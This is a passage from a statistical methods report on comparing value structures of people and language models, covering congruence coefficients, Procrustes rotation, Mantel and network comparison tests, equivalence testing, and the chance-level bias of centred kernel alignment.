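The standard R package for multidimensional scaling, smacof, calculates φ from the distances within each map, so even unrelated maps score well above zero. Borg and Mair mixed the coordinates of 100 random points with increasing amounts of noise and compared each noisy map with the original.

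| Share of noise in the second map | *r* of the coordinates | φ of the distances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .99 | 1.00 |
| 50% | .71 | .89 |
| 100% | .08 | .81 |

With 15,000 points and pure noise, *r* dropped to .011 while φ remained at .818. φ has this floor because two random points in a disc of radius 1 are on average 0.905 apart and their average squared distance is 1, so φ approaches 0.905², or .82, when the two maps are unrelated. Some programs convert φ to a coefficient of alienation, √(1 − φ²), which should be 1 for unrelated maps but is about .58.

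A worked example in *Congruence* (Abdi, 2022) shows how a high average inflates φ even when the data aren't distances. Two experts rate six wines on three scales. φ is .92 for the raw ratings, but it still averages .75 when one expert's wines are shuffled, because every rating is positive. (Both figures are this report's own calculations.) Subtracting each scale's average lowers the observed φ to .738, the value Abdi gives, and the average after shuffling to zero. Abdi's test with 10,000 shuffles gives a p-value of .026. Centring doesn't change the p-value, because the shuffled ratings have the same high average as the originals.

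Rules of thumb are a poor substitute for such a test. Lovik and colleagues cite proposed cut-offs ranging from .80 to .95 for calling two factors congruent. They also mention a list of positive numbers for which no reordering could bring φ below .67.

Their modification replaces each product *xᵢyᵢ* with its absolute value, so that factors still match when some signs have flipped. In data from 7,533 people, this identified matching factors more reliably. But it also raises the score expected by chance. Two long lists of independent normal numbers would score about 2/π, or .64, whereas the original coefficient would be near zero. The modification would also be a bad choice for comparing value structures, because it counts a conflict between values as compatibility.

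### Random data that fitted a theory

Chance fit has also been a problem in factor analysis, where the map coordinates are replaced by tables of loadings, which record how strongly each scale relates to each factor. Hurley and Cattell's program rotated a table of loadings towards the pattern that a theory predicted, and Hurley and Cattell warned that it could make almost any data fit almost any hypothesis. Their method was less constrained than Schönemann's because it let the factors correlate, so each axis could turn separately.

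In 1967, John Horn generated random data, factor-analysed them and rotated the results towards a theoretical pattern. The rotated loadings could pass for support for the theory, and a researcher who saw only the rotated table could not have told that the data were random.

In *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, Korth and Tucker (1975) examined how well random factors usually match. They matched simulated chance factors by Tucker's method and published tables of the resulting coefficients. The results were regular enough to suggest an underlying formula, but they couldn't find one. In 1997, Sampo Paunonen ran simulations specifically for orthogonal Procrustes rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles.

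By then, Procrustes rotation also had defenders. The dispute concerned the five-factor model of personality, which describes people by their neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The five factors repeatedly fitted poorly in confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a model specified in advance reproduces the observed correlations. McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, found this poor fit in 229 adults, even though the scales came close to the usual five-factor pattern. They attributed it to the method's assumptions and proposed rotating each new set of loadings towards the established ones instead. With this rotation, Chinese and Japanese versions of the questionnaire clearly reproduced the five factors.

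Unlike Hurley and Cattell's program, this method compared the fit with chance. *Tableplot* (Kwan, Lu and Friendly, 2009) describes how Paunonen and colleagues simulated the congruence of randomly matched factors in 1992. If fewer than 5% of random matches scored as high as the real one, they treated the factors as related. McCrae and colleagues extended the test to individual scales and to the whole table.

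This seems a good answer to Horn. The personality questionnaire has 30 scales and five factors, so each table contains 150 loadings, and a rigid rotation can adjust only ten angles to make them match. The chance level of congruence for the whole table is about .35 by the approximation above, assuming the loadings average zero. Kwan and colleagues examine translations whose congruence is between .89 and .95, far more than rotation could produce from random numbers.

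Two structures can score high overall and still match badly in places. In the translation with a total of .89, one scale reached only .59. Kwan and colleagues object that neither the coefficient nor its significance test shows which loadings are mismatched, and they recommend plotting the differences. The same check works on a value map, where the gaps between matching points after the fit show which values are out of place. These gaps need some caution, though, because one badly placed value can turn the whole map during rotation and make other values look misplaced too.

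Kwan and colleagues also mention a 1999 test by Chan and colleagues for whether φ differs from 1. Lovik and colleagues cite the problem that tests of whether φ differs from zero can be significant even for factors known to differ from each other.

### What a flat map loses

Noise in the data lowers *r* even when the underlying structures are identical. In Borg and Mair's simulation, an equal mix of structure and noise in one map reduced *r* to .71. If both maps contained that much independent noise, *r* would fall to about .50 and the disparity would be 0.75, the same as for the diamond with two values swapped.

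Flattening a correlation matrix into a map loses further information. A flat map of ten values represents their 45 correlations with 20 coordinates. Four of those 20 numbers only fix the map's position, direction and size, which leaves 16 to describe the structure. For 19 values, 34 numbers represent 171 correlations. Two structures that differ mainly in a third dimension can therefore have nearly identical flat maps, and a Procrustes fit between those maps will miss the difference.

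The usual measure of this loss is stress. It is calculated by summing the squared errors in the map's distances, dividing by the sum of the squared distances, and taking the square root. For the German work values, stress was .172 for the West and .112 for the East, which Borg and Mair describe as a highly significant fit.

Squaring the Western map's .172 gives an error of only 3% of the total squared distance, but most of that total comes from the distances' average length. If the points were spread evenly over a disc, differences between distances would make up only about 18% of it. On this rough estimate, the Western map misses about a sixth of the variation in distances between values, and the Eastern map misses about 7%. The maps also came from ordinal scaling, which tries to preserve only the order of the correlations and so had already discarded differences in their size.

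A flat map can also show structure that isn't in the data. If four values are unrelated apart from the effect of centring, every correlation between them is −.33 and every distance is the same. No flat map can keep four points equally far apart, so the best one is a square, with a stress of .17, which looks like a small value circle. All three orders around the square fit equally well, and the program's starting point determines which one appears. Two identical correlation matrices could therefore produce maps with an *r* of only .50.

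A shared starting point is more dangerous because it can make unrelated structures match. If a researcher starts both the human and the model map from the theorised circle, as Schwartz and colleagues did with their human data, values with weak relations may stay near their starting places in both maps. Shuffling the labels on the finished maps won't detect this, because the starting point has already put the values in the same order. The researcher has to shuffle the labels on one correlation matrix, redo its map from the same starting point, and repeat the Procrustes fit for each shuffle.

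## What do permutation tests show about two correlation matrices or networks?

A permutation test on two value structures can shuffle either the value labels or the respondents, and the meaning of a low p-value depends on which. Shuffling the value labels of one matrix tests the null hypothesis that the structures are unrelated, so a low p-value is evidence for a match. Shuffling respondents between the two groups tests the null hypothesis that the structures are equal, so a low p-value is evidence against a match.

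| | Shuffling value labels | Shuffling respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The structures are unrelated | Both groups come from the same population |
| Data needed | Two finished matrices | Every respondent's answers |
| Low p-value | The structures are more alike than chance | The groups differ somewhere |
| High p-value | No evidence of a relation | No evidence of a difference |
| Usual names | Mantel test, quadratic assignment procedure | Network Comparison Test |

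Tests on large samples often reject both hypotheses, because two structures can be clearly related and still differ in places. The value circles of two countries would probably give that result.

### Shuffling the labels

Nathan Mantel developed the Mantel test for cancer research in 1967, to detect clusters of cases by testing whether those close together on the map also tended to occur at about the same time. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes the procedure, which Mantel considered suitable for any two tables of distances over the same items. The steps for comparing the value structures of people and a model are as follows.

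1. Correlate the two lists of distances.
2. Put the model's value labels in a random order, and rearrange the rows and columns of its matrix together to match.
3. Correlate the lists again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times, and count the shuffles, *b*, that score at least as high as the real arrangement.

The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*)/(*K* + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real arrangement, which is itself one of the possible orders, and keeps *p* above zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is .0001.

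Mantel's own score, the sum of the products of matching distances, gives the same p-value as the Pearson correlation because shuffling changes neither list's mean nor its spread. The cosine does too, so a label test removes the problem of its high baseline. The earlier model whose distances ran exactly opposite to the human ones had a cosine of .92, but every relabelling would score at least as high, so its p-value is 1. Researchers can calibrate centred kernel alignment in the same way.

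Social network researchers call the same test the quadratic assignment procedure. A sociologist might use it to test whether employees who ask each other for advice also tend to be friends. *Differential analysis of biological networks* (2015) applies label shuffling to pairs of biological networks and derives a normal approximation that can replace the shuffling when networks are large. With 10 or 19 values, a computer can run thousands of shuffles in seconds.

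### How few values are too few?

Four values have only 24 possible label orders, so a researcher can try them all. In the earlier invented example, model A's distances had a Pearson correlation of .73 with the human ones, and model B's had .83. No other order of model A's labels gives a correlation as high as the real order, so its p-value is 1/24, or .042. For model B, swapping self-enhancement and self-transcendence raises the correlation to .94, so its p-value is 2/24, or .083. Model B's correlation is higher but isn't significant at the 5% level. The p-value of a label test is therefore a poor measure of how similar two structures are.

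Symmetry makes the limit stricter. As with the diamond-shaped maps, even a perfect match between two regular circles of four values has a p-value of 1/3, because 8 of the 24 label orders only rotate or flip the circle and so match equally well.

| Number of values | Possible label orders | Orders that leave a regular circle unchanged | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 | .33 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | .083 |
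| 6 | 720 | 12 | .017 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 14 | .003 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 20 | .000006 |

Nili and colleagues recommend at least seven items for a label test. Their software requires 20 because they had not validated the procedure for small sets, so even the 19 refined values are one short. Later simulations in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos, 2023) produced false positives in 4% of tests with five items and 5% with ten, at or just below the 5% target.

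With too few values, the test is also likely to miss real relations. When Quilodrán and colleagues simulated distances with a correlation of .5, the test detected it 14% of the time with five items, 92% with ten and practically always with 25. They generated the distances directly, leaving out the errors shared by distances that involve the same value, so the test may be less powerful on real questionnaires.

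The Mantel test had much less power when they built the correlation into measurements of single items and then converted these to distances. With ten items and a correlation of .5, the test detected it only 15% of the time. Results were similar for a correlation of −.5, and the average Mantel correlation was slightly positive. This is because distances between single measurements don't record which item scored higher. If a model ranked ten values in the reverse of the human order, with the same spacing, the gap between any two values would be the same for both, and the Mantel correlation would be 1. A researcher who wants to compare value profiles should therefore correlate the average ratings themselves.

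### Testing for a circle

In 1987, the psychologists Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published a label test for theories that, like Schwartz's, predict an order but no exact distances. The researcher lists every case in which the theory predicts that one pair of values should be closer than another. The score, later called the correspondence index, is

(predictions met − predictions violated)/(all predictions).

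The correspondence index is 1 if the data meet every prediction about which correlations are larger than others, and 0 if they meet and violate equally many. The researcher then shuffles the labels to see how often a random order scores at least as high. Psychologists often use this test on John Holland's theory of vocational interests, which places six types of interest around a hexagon. The theory makes 72 predictions, and a perfect result has a p-value of 12/720, or .017.

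Ten values spaced equally around a circle form 45 pairs. There are ten pairs at each distance from one to four steps, and the other five are opposites, five steps apart. Comparing each pair with every pair that is a different number of steps apart gives 800 predictions.

Data with no circular structure can pass this test. Suppose the ten values form two groups, each made up of five neighbours on the theoretical circle. All distances within a group are equally short, and all distances between the groups are equally long. These data meet 360 of the 800 predictions, violate 60 and tie on the rest, so the index is .375. Of the 126 ways to divide ten values into two groups of five, only the five divisions into neighbouring halves score this high, so the p-value is 5/126, or .040. (These figures are this report's calculation.) A model that had learned only to separate selfish values from unselfish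 ones might pass in much the same way. Comparing the circle's score with that of a two-group structure would help reveal this.

### When shuffling the labels misleads

A label test requires the items to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the probability of the data. Exchangeability often fails in ecology because nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation).

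Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of variables, each varying smoothly across a map but independent of the other. They sampled both at the same 50 or 200 sites and ran a Mantel test at the 5% level. With the strongest autocorrelation, the test was significant in 25% to 40% of simulations with 50 sites, and in up to 55% with 200.

The false positives arise because neighbouring sites have similar values on both variables, so small distances on one tend to coincide with small distances on the other. Shuffling one variable breaks up its smooth pattern, so the shuffled correlations vary much less than correlations between two independent smooth variables. As a result, an ordinary chance correlation looks extreme.

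Ecologists had tried to solve this with the partial Mantel test, which controls for a third distance matrix, such as the geographic distance between sites. It uses the partial correlation

*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏)/√((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

If two matrices correlate at .50 with each other and each correlate at .60 with geographic distance, their partial correlation is (.50 − .36)/.64, or .22. Guillot and Rousset found that the partial test still gave far too many false positives. Controlling for distance removes only a straight-line trend, so most of the spatial pattern remains and shuffling still destroys it. With real elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon and simulated infection rates independent of elevation, the false positive rate was 27.5%.

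In a 2010 review, Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin had called these tests statistically valid. Guillot and Rousset suspected that the simulations behind this claim contained little or no autocorrelation at the scale of the sampled area. In *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?* (2015), Legendre, Fortin and Borcard concluded that using the test to control for spatial correlation is incorrect. Quilodrán and colleagues defend some uses of the test. In their simulations, the false positive rate stayed at or below 5% when only one of the two variables was autocorrelated, but exceeded 5% when both were.

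According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015), Legendre and colleagues approve of the Mantel test for people who are truly working with dissimilarity matrices. Comparisons of value structures seem to meet that condition. Guillot and Rousset consider this kind of advice too vague, because distances are only a way of representing data, and whether shuffling is valid depends on how the data arose. Their objection is stronger, since two dissimilarity matrices can share an unwanted cause as easily as any other data.

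For values, the shared cause could be overlapping vocabulary, as in the items about power and achievement. A label test would then correctly reject the hypothesis that the structures are unrelated, but the relation would come from the questionnaire. Adding a matrix of wording similarity to a partial Mantel test could fail to correct for this, for the same reason that adding geographic distance did.

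Restricting the shuffles is safer. Crabot et al. (2019) proposed randomising ecological data in a way that keeps their spatial pattern, which brings the false positive rate back to a reasonable level. A researcher comparing value structures could shuffle labels only within Schwartz's higher-order groups. If hedonism is its own group, the groups contain two, one, two, three and two values, which allows 2 × 1 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 48 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/48, or .021. A significant result would show that the model matched some of the finer human structure, not only the division into groups.

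### How partial-correlation networks are estimated

Researchers who shuffle respondents usually compare networks of partial correlations. The formula for the partial Mantel test gives a partial correlation when there is only one other variable to control for. If two values correlate at .40, and each correlates at .60 with a third, their partial correlation is .06. To control for all the other values at once, the researcher inverts the correlation matrix to get *P*. The partial correlation between values *i* and *j* is then −*pᵢⱼ*/√(*pᵢᵢpⱼⱼ*).

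These estimates are noisy in small samples. With 19 values and 100 respondents, an estimated link of .15 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.07 to .35. Researchers therefore tend to use the graphical lasso, which sets weak links to exactly zero. If *R* is the observed correlation matrix, the method looks for the *P* that maximises

log det *P* − tr(*RP*) − λΣ|*pᵢⱼ*|.

The first two terms measure how well the network fits the data, and the last is a penalty on its links. A larger λ removes more links. As *Moderated Network Models* (2018) describes, the Network Comparison Test chooses λ with the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), which is

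EBIC = −2*L* + *E* log *N* + 4γ*E* log *k*,

where *L* is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit), *E* the number of links, *N* the number of respondents, *k* the number of variables and γ a setting that is usually 0.5 for continuous data. The best network has the lowest EBIC.

The number of links the criterion keeps depends on the sample size. For ten values, it keeps a link only if the partial correlation is at least roughly .30 with 100 respondents, .15 with 500 and .05 with 5,000. These thresholds are this report's own approximation and ignore how the lasso also shrinks the links it keeps. Two samples of different sizes from the same population can therefore produce quite different networks. *Modelling Identity Disturbance*, a study of a personality questionnaire, addresses this by repeatedly drawing subsamples of the larger dataset that are the same size as the smaller one. A comparison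 between 1,000 people and 50,000 model runs would need the same subsampling.

Very small samples can prevent estimation. In the simulations in *Moderated Network Models*, the estimation required positive definite covariance matrices, but splitting 30 or 46 respondents into two groups sometimes produced matrices that were not positive definite.

Centring causes a further problem for value questionnaires. If each person's scores add up to zero, each value can be calculated from the others. Holding eight of ten values constant then fixes the sum of the remaining two, so one can rise only if the other falls by the same amount. Every partial correlation is exactly −1, and the correlation matrix has no inverse. Researchers can still estimate a network with the lasso's penalty or an adjustment by the software, but its links then depend partly on that penalty or adjustment. Dropping one value restores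 the inverse, but the remaining links depend on which value the researcher drops.

Leaving the scores uncentred isn't a full solution either. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) notes that an unmeasured variable influencing a whole set of items connects all of them in the network. A habit of rating everything highly would add such links, which have nothing to do with values. Ordinary correlations are often the better choice for comparing value structures, because they can be calculated even when scores add up to zero.

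### Shuffling respondents

The Network Comparison Test pools the respondents from both groups, assigns them at random to two new groups of the original sizes, and estimates a network for each. Repeating this many times shows how much two networks differ when group membership is meaningless. *Network-based methods for psychometric data of eating disorders* gives the p-value as the share of random assignments that produce a difference at least as large as the difference between the original groups.

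van Borkulo, van Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing network structures on three aspects*, introduce three versions of the test. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the strengths of a link in the two networks, the statistics are as follows.

| What the researcher compares | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Structure | *M*, the largest value of \|*w*₁ − *w*₂\| over all links |
| Overall strength | *S* = \|Σ\|*w*₁\| − Σ\|*w*₂\|\| |
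| A single link | \|*w*₁ − *w*₂\| for that link |

A result for *S* alone is close to useless for comparing value structures, because overall strength ignores where the links are and, by default, whether they are positive or negative. In the first invented example, groups A and B had correlations of opposite sign for four of the six pairs of values. All the correlations were either 1 or −1, so if they served as links, both groups would have a total strength of 6 and *S* would be zero.

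The software runs only 100 shuffles by default, although van Borkulo, Epskamp and Jones recommend at least 1,000 in its manual, *Statistical Comparison of Two Networks Based on Several Invariance Measures*. With 100 shuffles, if the true p-value is .05, the estimate can easily fall anywhere between .01 and .09.

This test requires respondents to be exchangeable between the groups, and differences in the groups' average value scores can violate that. Suppose power and achievement are uncorrelated among people and among model characters, but the characters average one standard deviation higher on both. If the groups are equally large, pooling them produces a correlation of .25/1.25, or .20, because the characters tend to score higher on both values. The shuffled groups then have a correlation of about .20 on average, although it is zero in both real groups. Subtracting the group's average for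 each value from its respondents' scores before shuffling prevents this.

Different averages can also distort the estimated links. *Slow Context, Fast Symptoms* (2026) reports simulations in which two groups had identical links among 12 psychiatric symptoms, but one group was more prone to every symptom. The structure test's false positive rate was close to the intended 5%, but the test of overall strength gave too many false positives when the networks were dense, especially with 1,000 people per group. The simulated symptoms were either present or absent, so the result may not apply to six-point ratings. But something similar could happen if a model rates nearly everything at the top of the scale, because that leaves little room for its answers to vary together.

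### Jennrich's test

In 1970, the statistician Robert Jennrich published a test for equal correlation matrices that needs no shuffling. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two matrices and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sample sizes, the calculation starts from their weighted average, *R̄*, and from

*Z* = √(*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)) × *R̄*⁻¹(*R*₁ − *R*₂).

The test statistic is

χ² = ½ tr(*Z*²) − *z*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*z*,

where *z* is the diagonal of *Z*, and *W* is the identity matrix plus the element-by-element product of *R̄* and its inverse. If the two populations have the same correlations, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *k*(*k* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For ten values, that is 45 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 61.7. The test assumes independent respondents and normally distributed scores. It also needs the inverse of *R̄*, so the researcher has to drop a value if the scores are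 fully centred.

When all the correlations are near zero, the statistic simplifies to *n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) times the sum of the squared differences between matching correlations, so small differences across the whole matrix add up. With 300 respondents in each group and identical populations, the statistic averages 45. If all 45 correlations differ by .07, it averages 78, well above the threshold. If one correlation differs by .30 and the rest are equal, it averages only 58.5, so the test will usually miss the difference.

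*Differential Network Analysis* (2020) also notes that tests on whole correlation matrices detect many coordinated small changes better than a few large ones. The *M* statistic is better at detecting a few large changes, because it depends only on the largest difference. With 300 respondents per group, a test of the single correlation that differs by .30 would typically be significant, even after correcting for 45 tests. A model that matched people on every pair of values except one could therefore pass Jennrich's test and fail a test based on *M*.

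### Too few respondents, or too many

Van Borkulo and colleagues report that the Network Comparison Test has sufficient power when both the samples and the differences are large. In their simulations of dense networks with ten variables, the structure test detected a difference 79% of the time with 500 people per group and 92% of the time with 750. With 20 variables, it detected a difference only 16% and 26% of the time. Value networks are usually dense, so a researcher who compared 19 values in samples of this size would probably miss most differences of that kind.

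Even so, researchers sometimes present non-significant results as evidence of similarity. *Networking trait resilience* compares people with better and worse mental health at two points in time. The structure test gave p-values of .09 and .39, and the paper describes the absence of significant differences as "suggesting consistent connectivity patterns". The p-value of .09 is weak support for this, since the same difference could have been significant in somewhat larger samples.

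Very large samples cause the reverse problem. *Rethinking Group Differences in Psychopathology Networks* (2026) applies the Network Comparison Test to groups of 11,717 and 11,566 people. With groups that large, a difference of .026 between two ordinary correlations near zero would be significant at the 5% level, although few psychologists would care about it.

A researcher comparing two language models, or two prompts for the same model, can keep adding runs until almost any difference is significant (whether repeated runs should count as respondents is a separate problem). When a model is compared with people, the size of the human sample limits the precision. With 1,000 people and 1,000 runs, the smallest significant difference between two correlations near zero is about .09, and increasing the runs to 100,000 lowers it only to .06. With the 53,472 people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data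 and a million runs, it would be less than .01. A significant difference would then be almost certain, since no model is likely to reproduce every human correlation to two decimal places.

Bayesian methods can distinguish evidence for equality from a lack of evidence. *Bayes Factor Tests for Group Differences in Ordinal and Binary Graphical Models* (Marsman, Waldorp and colleagues, 2025) calculates a Bayes factor for each link, which measures how much the data change the odds that the link differs between groups. If a difference starts with a probability of 50% and the data reduce it to 10%, the odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the Bayes factor is 9 in favour of equality. A Bayes factor near 1 means the data provide little evidence either way.

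In their simulations, this method identified differing links more accurately than the Network Comparison Test, although the gap narrowed as samples grew. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes, which may have helped it. The Bayes factor also depends on how large the researcher expects differences to be. Its null hypothesis is still exact equality, so with enough data it will favour even a trivial difference.

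### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the structures match. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match. The null hypothesis is that the true difference exceeds the margin, so a significant result is evidence that the difference is within it.

The usual way to show that two correlations differ by less than .10 is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of whether the difference is above −.10 and the other of whether it is below .10. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −.10 and .10. With 1,000 respondents per group and correlations near zero, the standard error is .045, so the observed difference must be smaller than .10 − 1.645 × .045, or about .03. With 5,000 per group, a difference of up to .067 is enough. Small samples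 therefore make it harder to claim a match, unlike in a test of equality, where they make it easier. Extra model runs also become useful, because they narrow the interval.

The strictest claim about a whole structure is that every correlation lies within the margin. For ten values, all 45 tests must succeed. They need no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure is enough to defeat the claim, but they do need a lot of data. If the two structures were truly identical and the margin were .10, two samples of 1,000 would almost never pass. Two samples of 5,000 would pass about 96% of the time. (This calculation is the report's own and treats the 45 differences as independent.)

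A less demanding claim is that the typical difference is small. To test it, the researcher calculates the root mean square of the 45 differences, corrects it for sampling noise and uses a bootstrap to find its upper confidence limit. If that limit is below the margin, the structures are equivalent on average. An average can hide a serious mismatch, though. The root mean square is .10 when 44 of the differences are zero and the other is .67, which is enough to turn a clear conflict between two values into a clear compatibility. Reporting the largest difference as well would reveal such a mismatch.

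Researchers have to base the margin on something other than the results being compared, because anyone who already knows that the largest difference is .14 can choose a margin of .20 and declare a match. One option is to use the typical difference between human groups that researchers already regard as sharing a structure.

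## What does centred kernel alignment measure, and where has it misled?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities among a set of inputs in one system match those in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to compare the internal features of neural networks. Each network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers, one for each feature. For value structures, the values can serve as the inputs and the respondents as the features. Researchers can also give questionnaire items to two language models and compare their internal features directly, but the score can then be close to 1 even if the models have nothing in common.

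CKA became popular in 2019, when Simon Kornblith and colleagues tried it on networks with the same design and training but different random starting weights. It showed that the corresponding layers of these networks were alike, which several earlier measures had failed to do.

### From two tables of similarities to one score

Let *X* be a table with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each feature of the first system, and let *Y* be the same for the second system. Each row must represent the same input in both tables, but the tables can have different numbers of columns. The calculation has three steps.

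1. Subtract each column's average.
2. Calculate *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. Each entry of *K* is the similarity of two inputs in the first system, found by multiplying their features and adding up the products.
3. Compare the two tables of similarities with a cosine:

CKA = Σ*KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ*/√(Σ*Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ*Lᵢⱼ*²).

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Linear CKA, the version of centred kernel alignment that almost everyone uses, is identical to the RV coefficient, which the statisticians Robert and Escoufier introduced in 1976.

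In the earlier example of two diamond-shaped maps, the model's map had self-enhancement and conservation swapped. On each map, a value has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with its opposite, so the squared entries of each map's similarity table add up to 8. The maps have different pairs of opposites, so when the two tables are multiplied entry by entry, only the four diagonal products aren't zero. CKA is therefore 4/8, or .50, and all of it comes from comparing each value with itself.

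CKA doesn't change if a researcher rotates, reflects or reorders the features, or multiplies them all by the same number, but it does change if some features are stretched more than others. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, stays the same even under uneven stretching. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Kornblith and colleagues argued against measures that ignore uneven stretching because they give the same result for any data once there are at least as many features as inputs.

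Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA also measures how well the best linear readouts from the two systems agree, averaged over many possible prediction tasks. A linear readout is a weighted sum of features that predicts some property of the inputs.

### The link to representational similarity analysis

CKA compares similarities and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that this difference is superficial. The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs is

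*Dᵢⱼ* = *Kᵢᵢ* + *Kⱼⱼ* − 2*Kᵢⱼ*.

Centring a table means subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. This removes *Kᵢᵢ* and *Kⱼⱼ*, because one is constant along each row and the other along each column, and leaves only the centred −2*K*. The −2 doesn't affect the cosine because it appears in both systems. Linear CKA is therefore the same as RSA with squared Euclidean distances, if those distances are centred and compared by cosine.

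Without the centring, the cosine of two distance tables can't fall below a certain minimum, which Williams points out is 1/3 for three points on a plane. Suppose one system puts power and tradition at opposite ends of a line with hedonism halfway between them, and another puts power and tradition at the same spot with hedonism some distance away. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 1 and 1 in the second, so the cosine is 2/(√18 × √2), or .33, while CKA is zero.

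CKA can also use a nonlinear kernel, such as exp(−*D*/ℓ), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. This kernel treats all large distances as nearly equal, so the score depends mainly on which inputs are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA with a nonlinear kernel gave much the same results as linear CKA.

### High scores from unrelated data

The chance level of CKA is above zero even after centring. If a system has a great many random features, its similarity table has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. Two unrelated systems of this kind therefore have similar tables.

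For two unrelated systems with *d*₁ and *d*₂ random features that all vary equally and independently, CKA is on average about

√(*d*₁*d*₂/((*d*₁ + *n* + 1)(*d*₂ + *n* + 1))).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, take this formula from work by Smilde and colleagues on the RV coefficient. The following table applies it to two systems of equal width. (The figures are this report's own calculations.)

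| Inputs | Features in each system | Average CKA by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 57 | .50 |
| 57 | 4,096 | .99 |
| 1,024 | 57 | .05 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | .50 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | .80 |

Under these assumptions, if a researcher gave the 57 PVQ-RR items to two language models with 4,096 features each, a CKA of .98 would not be evidence of any similarity.

Real features are correlated with one another, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all shuffles of the inputs:

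average CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂)/(*n* − 1), where PR = (Σ*Kᵢᵢ*)²/Σ*Kᵢⱼ*².

The participation ratio (PR) measures a system's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its responses vary. For the diamond, PR is 4²/8, or 2, so the chance level is 2/3. The three possible orders around the diamond score 1, .50 and .50, which average 2/3 as expected. The mismatched map's score of .50 is therefore below chance. If the 57 questionnaire items varied in about ten directions inside each model, the chance level would be 10/56, or .18. With 30 directions, it would be .54.

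The same formula covers value structures estimated from people. Suppose researchers centre each person's answers, all ten values have equal variances, and the correlations between values are typically about .25 in absolute value. The effective dimension is then 10/(1 + 9 × .25²), or 6.4, and the chance level of CKA is 6.4/9, or .71. For 19 values, the chance level is about .50. These calculations are also the report's own. A published CKA of .75 between human and model value circles would be hard to interpret without knowing the chance level.

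Murphy and colleagues show how the problem affects brain research. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who looked at 720 pictures, and with magnetic recordings of three people who looked at 1,854. They then shuffled the brain data, so that the brain's response to a picture of a dog might be paired with the network's response to a chair. For the scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one, and for the magnetic recordings it was the same.

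Brain regions also have different chance levels, because they contain different numbers of measured points. A face-sensitive region had 60 points in one person, and the primary visual cortex had 1,104 in another. With random numbers in place of the brain data, the larger region would score about 2.8 times as high as the smaller one. A researcher comparing how well regions match a network could end up ranking them by size.

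Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a pattern common to all brain responses, since shuffled scans scored differently from random numbers. The exact formula for the chance level offers a simpler explanation. That level depends only on the effective dimension of the data, which shuffling the pictures doesn't change. Random numbers that vary independently have a higher effective dimension than real scans, so they score higher.

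### Correcting the bias

The excess comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables, where each input is compared with itself. The debiased version of CKA sets both diagonals to zero and changes the centring to allow for the missing entries. If *aᵢⱼ* is an entry of the table without its diagonal, *rᵢ* the total of row *i* and *t* the total of the whole table, each entry off the diagonal becomes

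*aᵢⱼ* − (*rᵢ* + *rⱼ*)/(*n* − 2) + *t*/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)).

Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two adjusted tables and can range from −1 to 1. For the diamond, the adjusted similarity is 1/3 between neighbours and −2/3 between opposites, so the maps with two values swapped score −.50. The three possible orders score 1, −.50 and −.50, for an average of zero.

According to Shi and colleagues, the debiased score averages exactly zero over all shuffles for any data, with a standard deviation of √(2/(*n*(*n* − 3))). The standard deviation is about .03 for 57 items but .17 for ten values, so a debiased score of .20 between two ten-value structures could easily be chance.

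With debiased CKA, Murphy and colleagues found no similarity between the networks and the shuffled or random data. The correctly paired scans scored slightly above zero and showed a pattern known from earlier studies, in which early visual areas match the early layers of a network and later areas match later layers. The magnetic recordings still showed no match, though the researchers think better noise reduction might reveal one.

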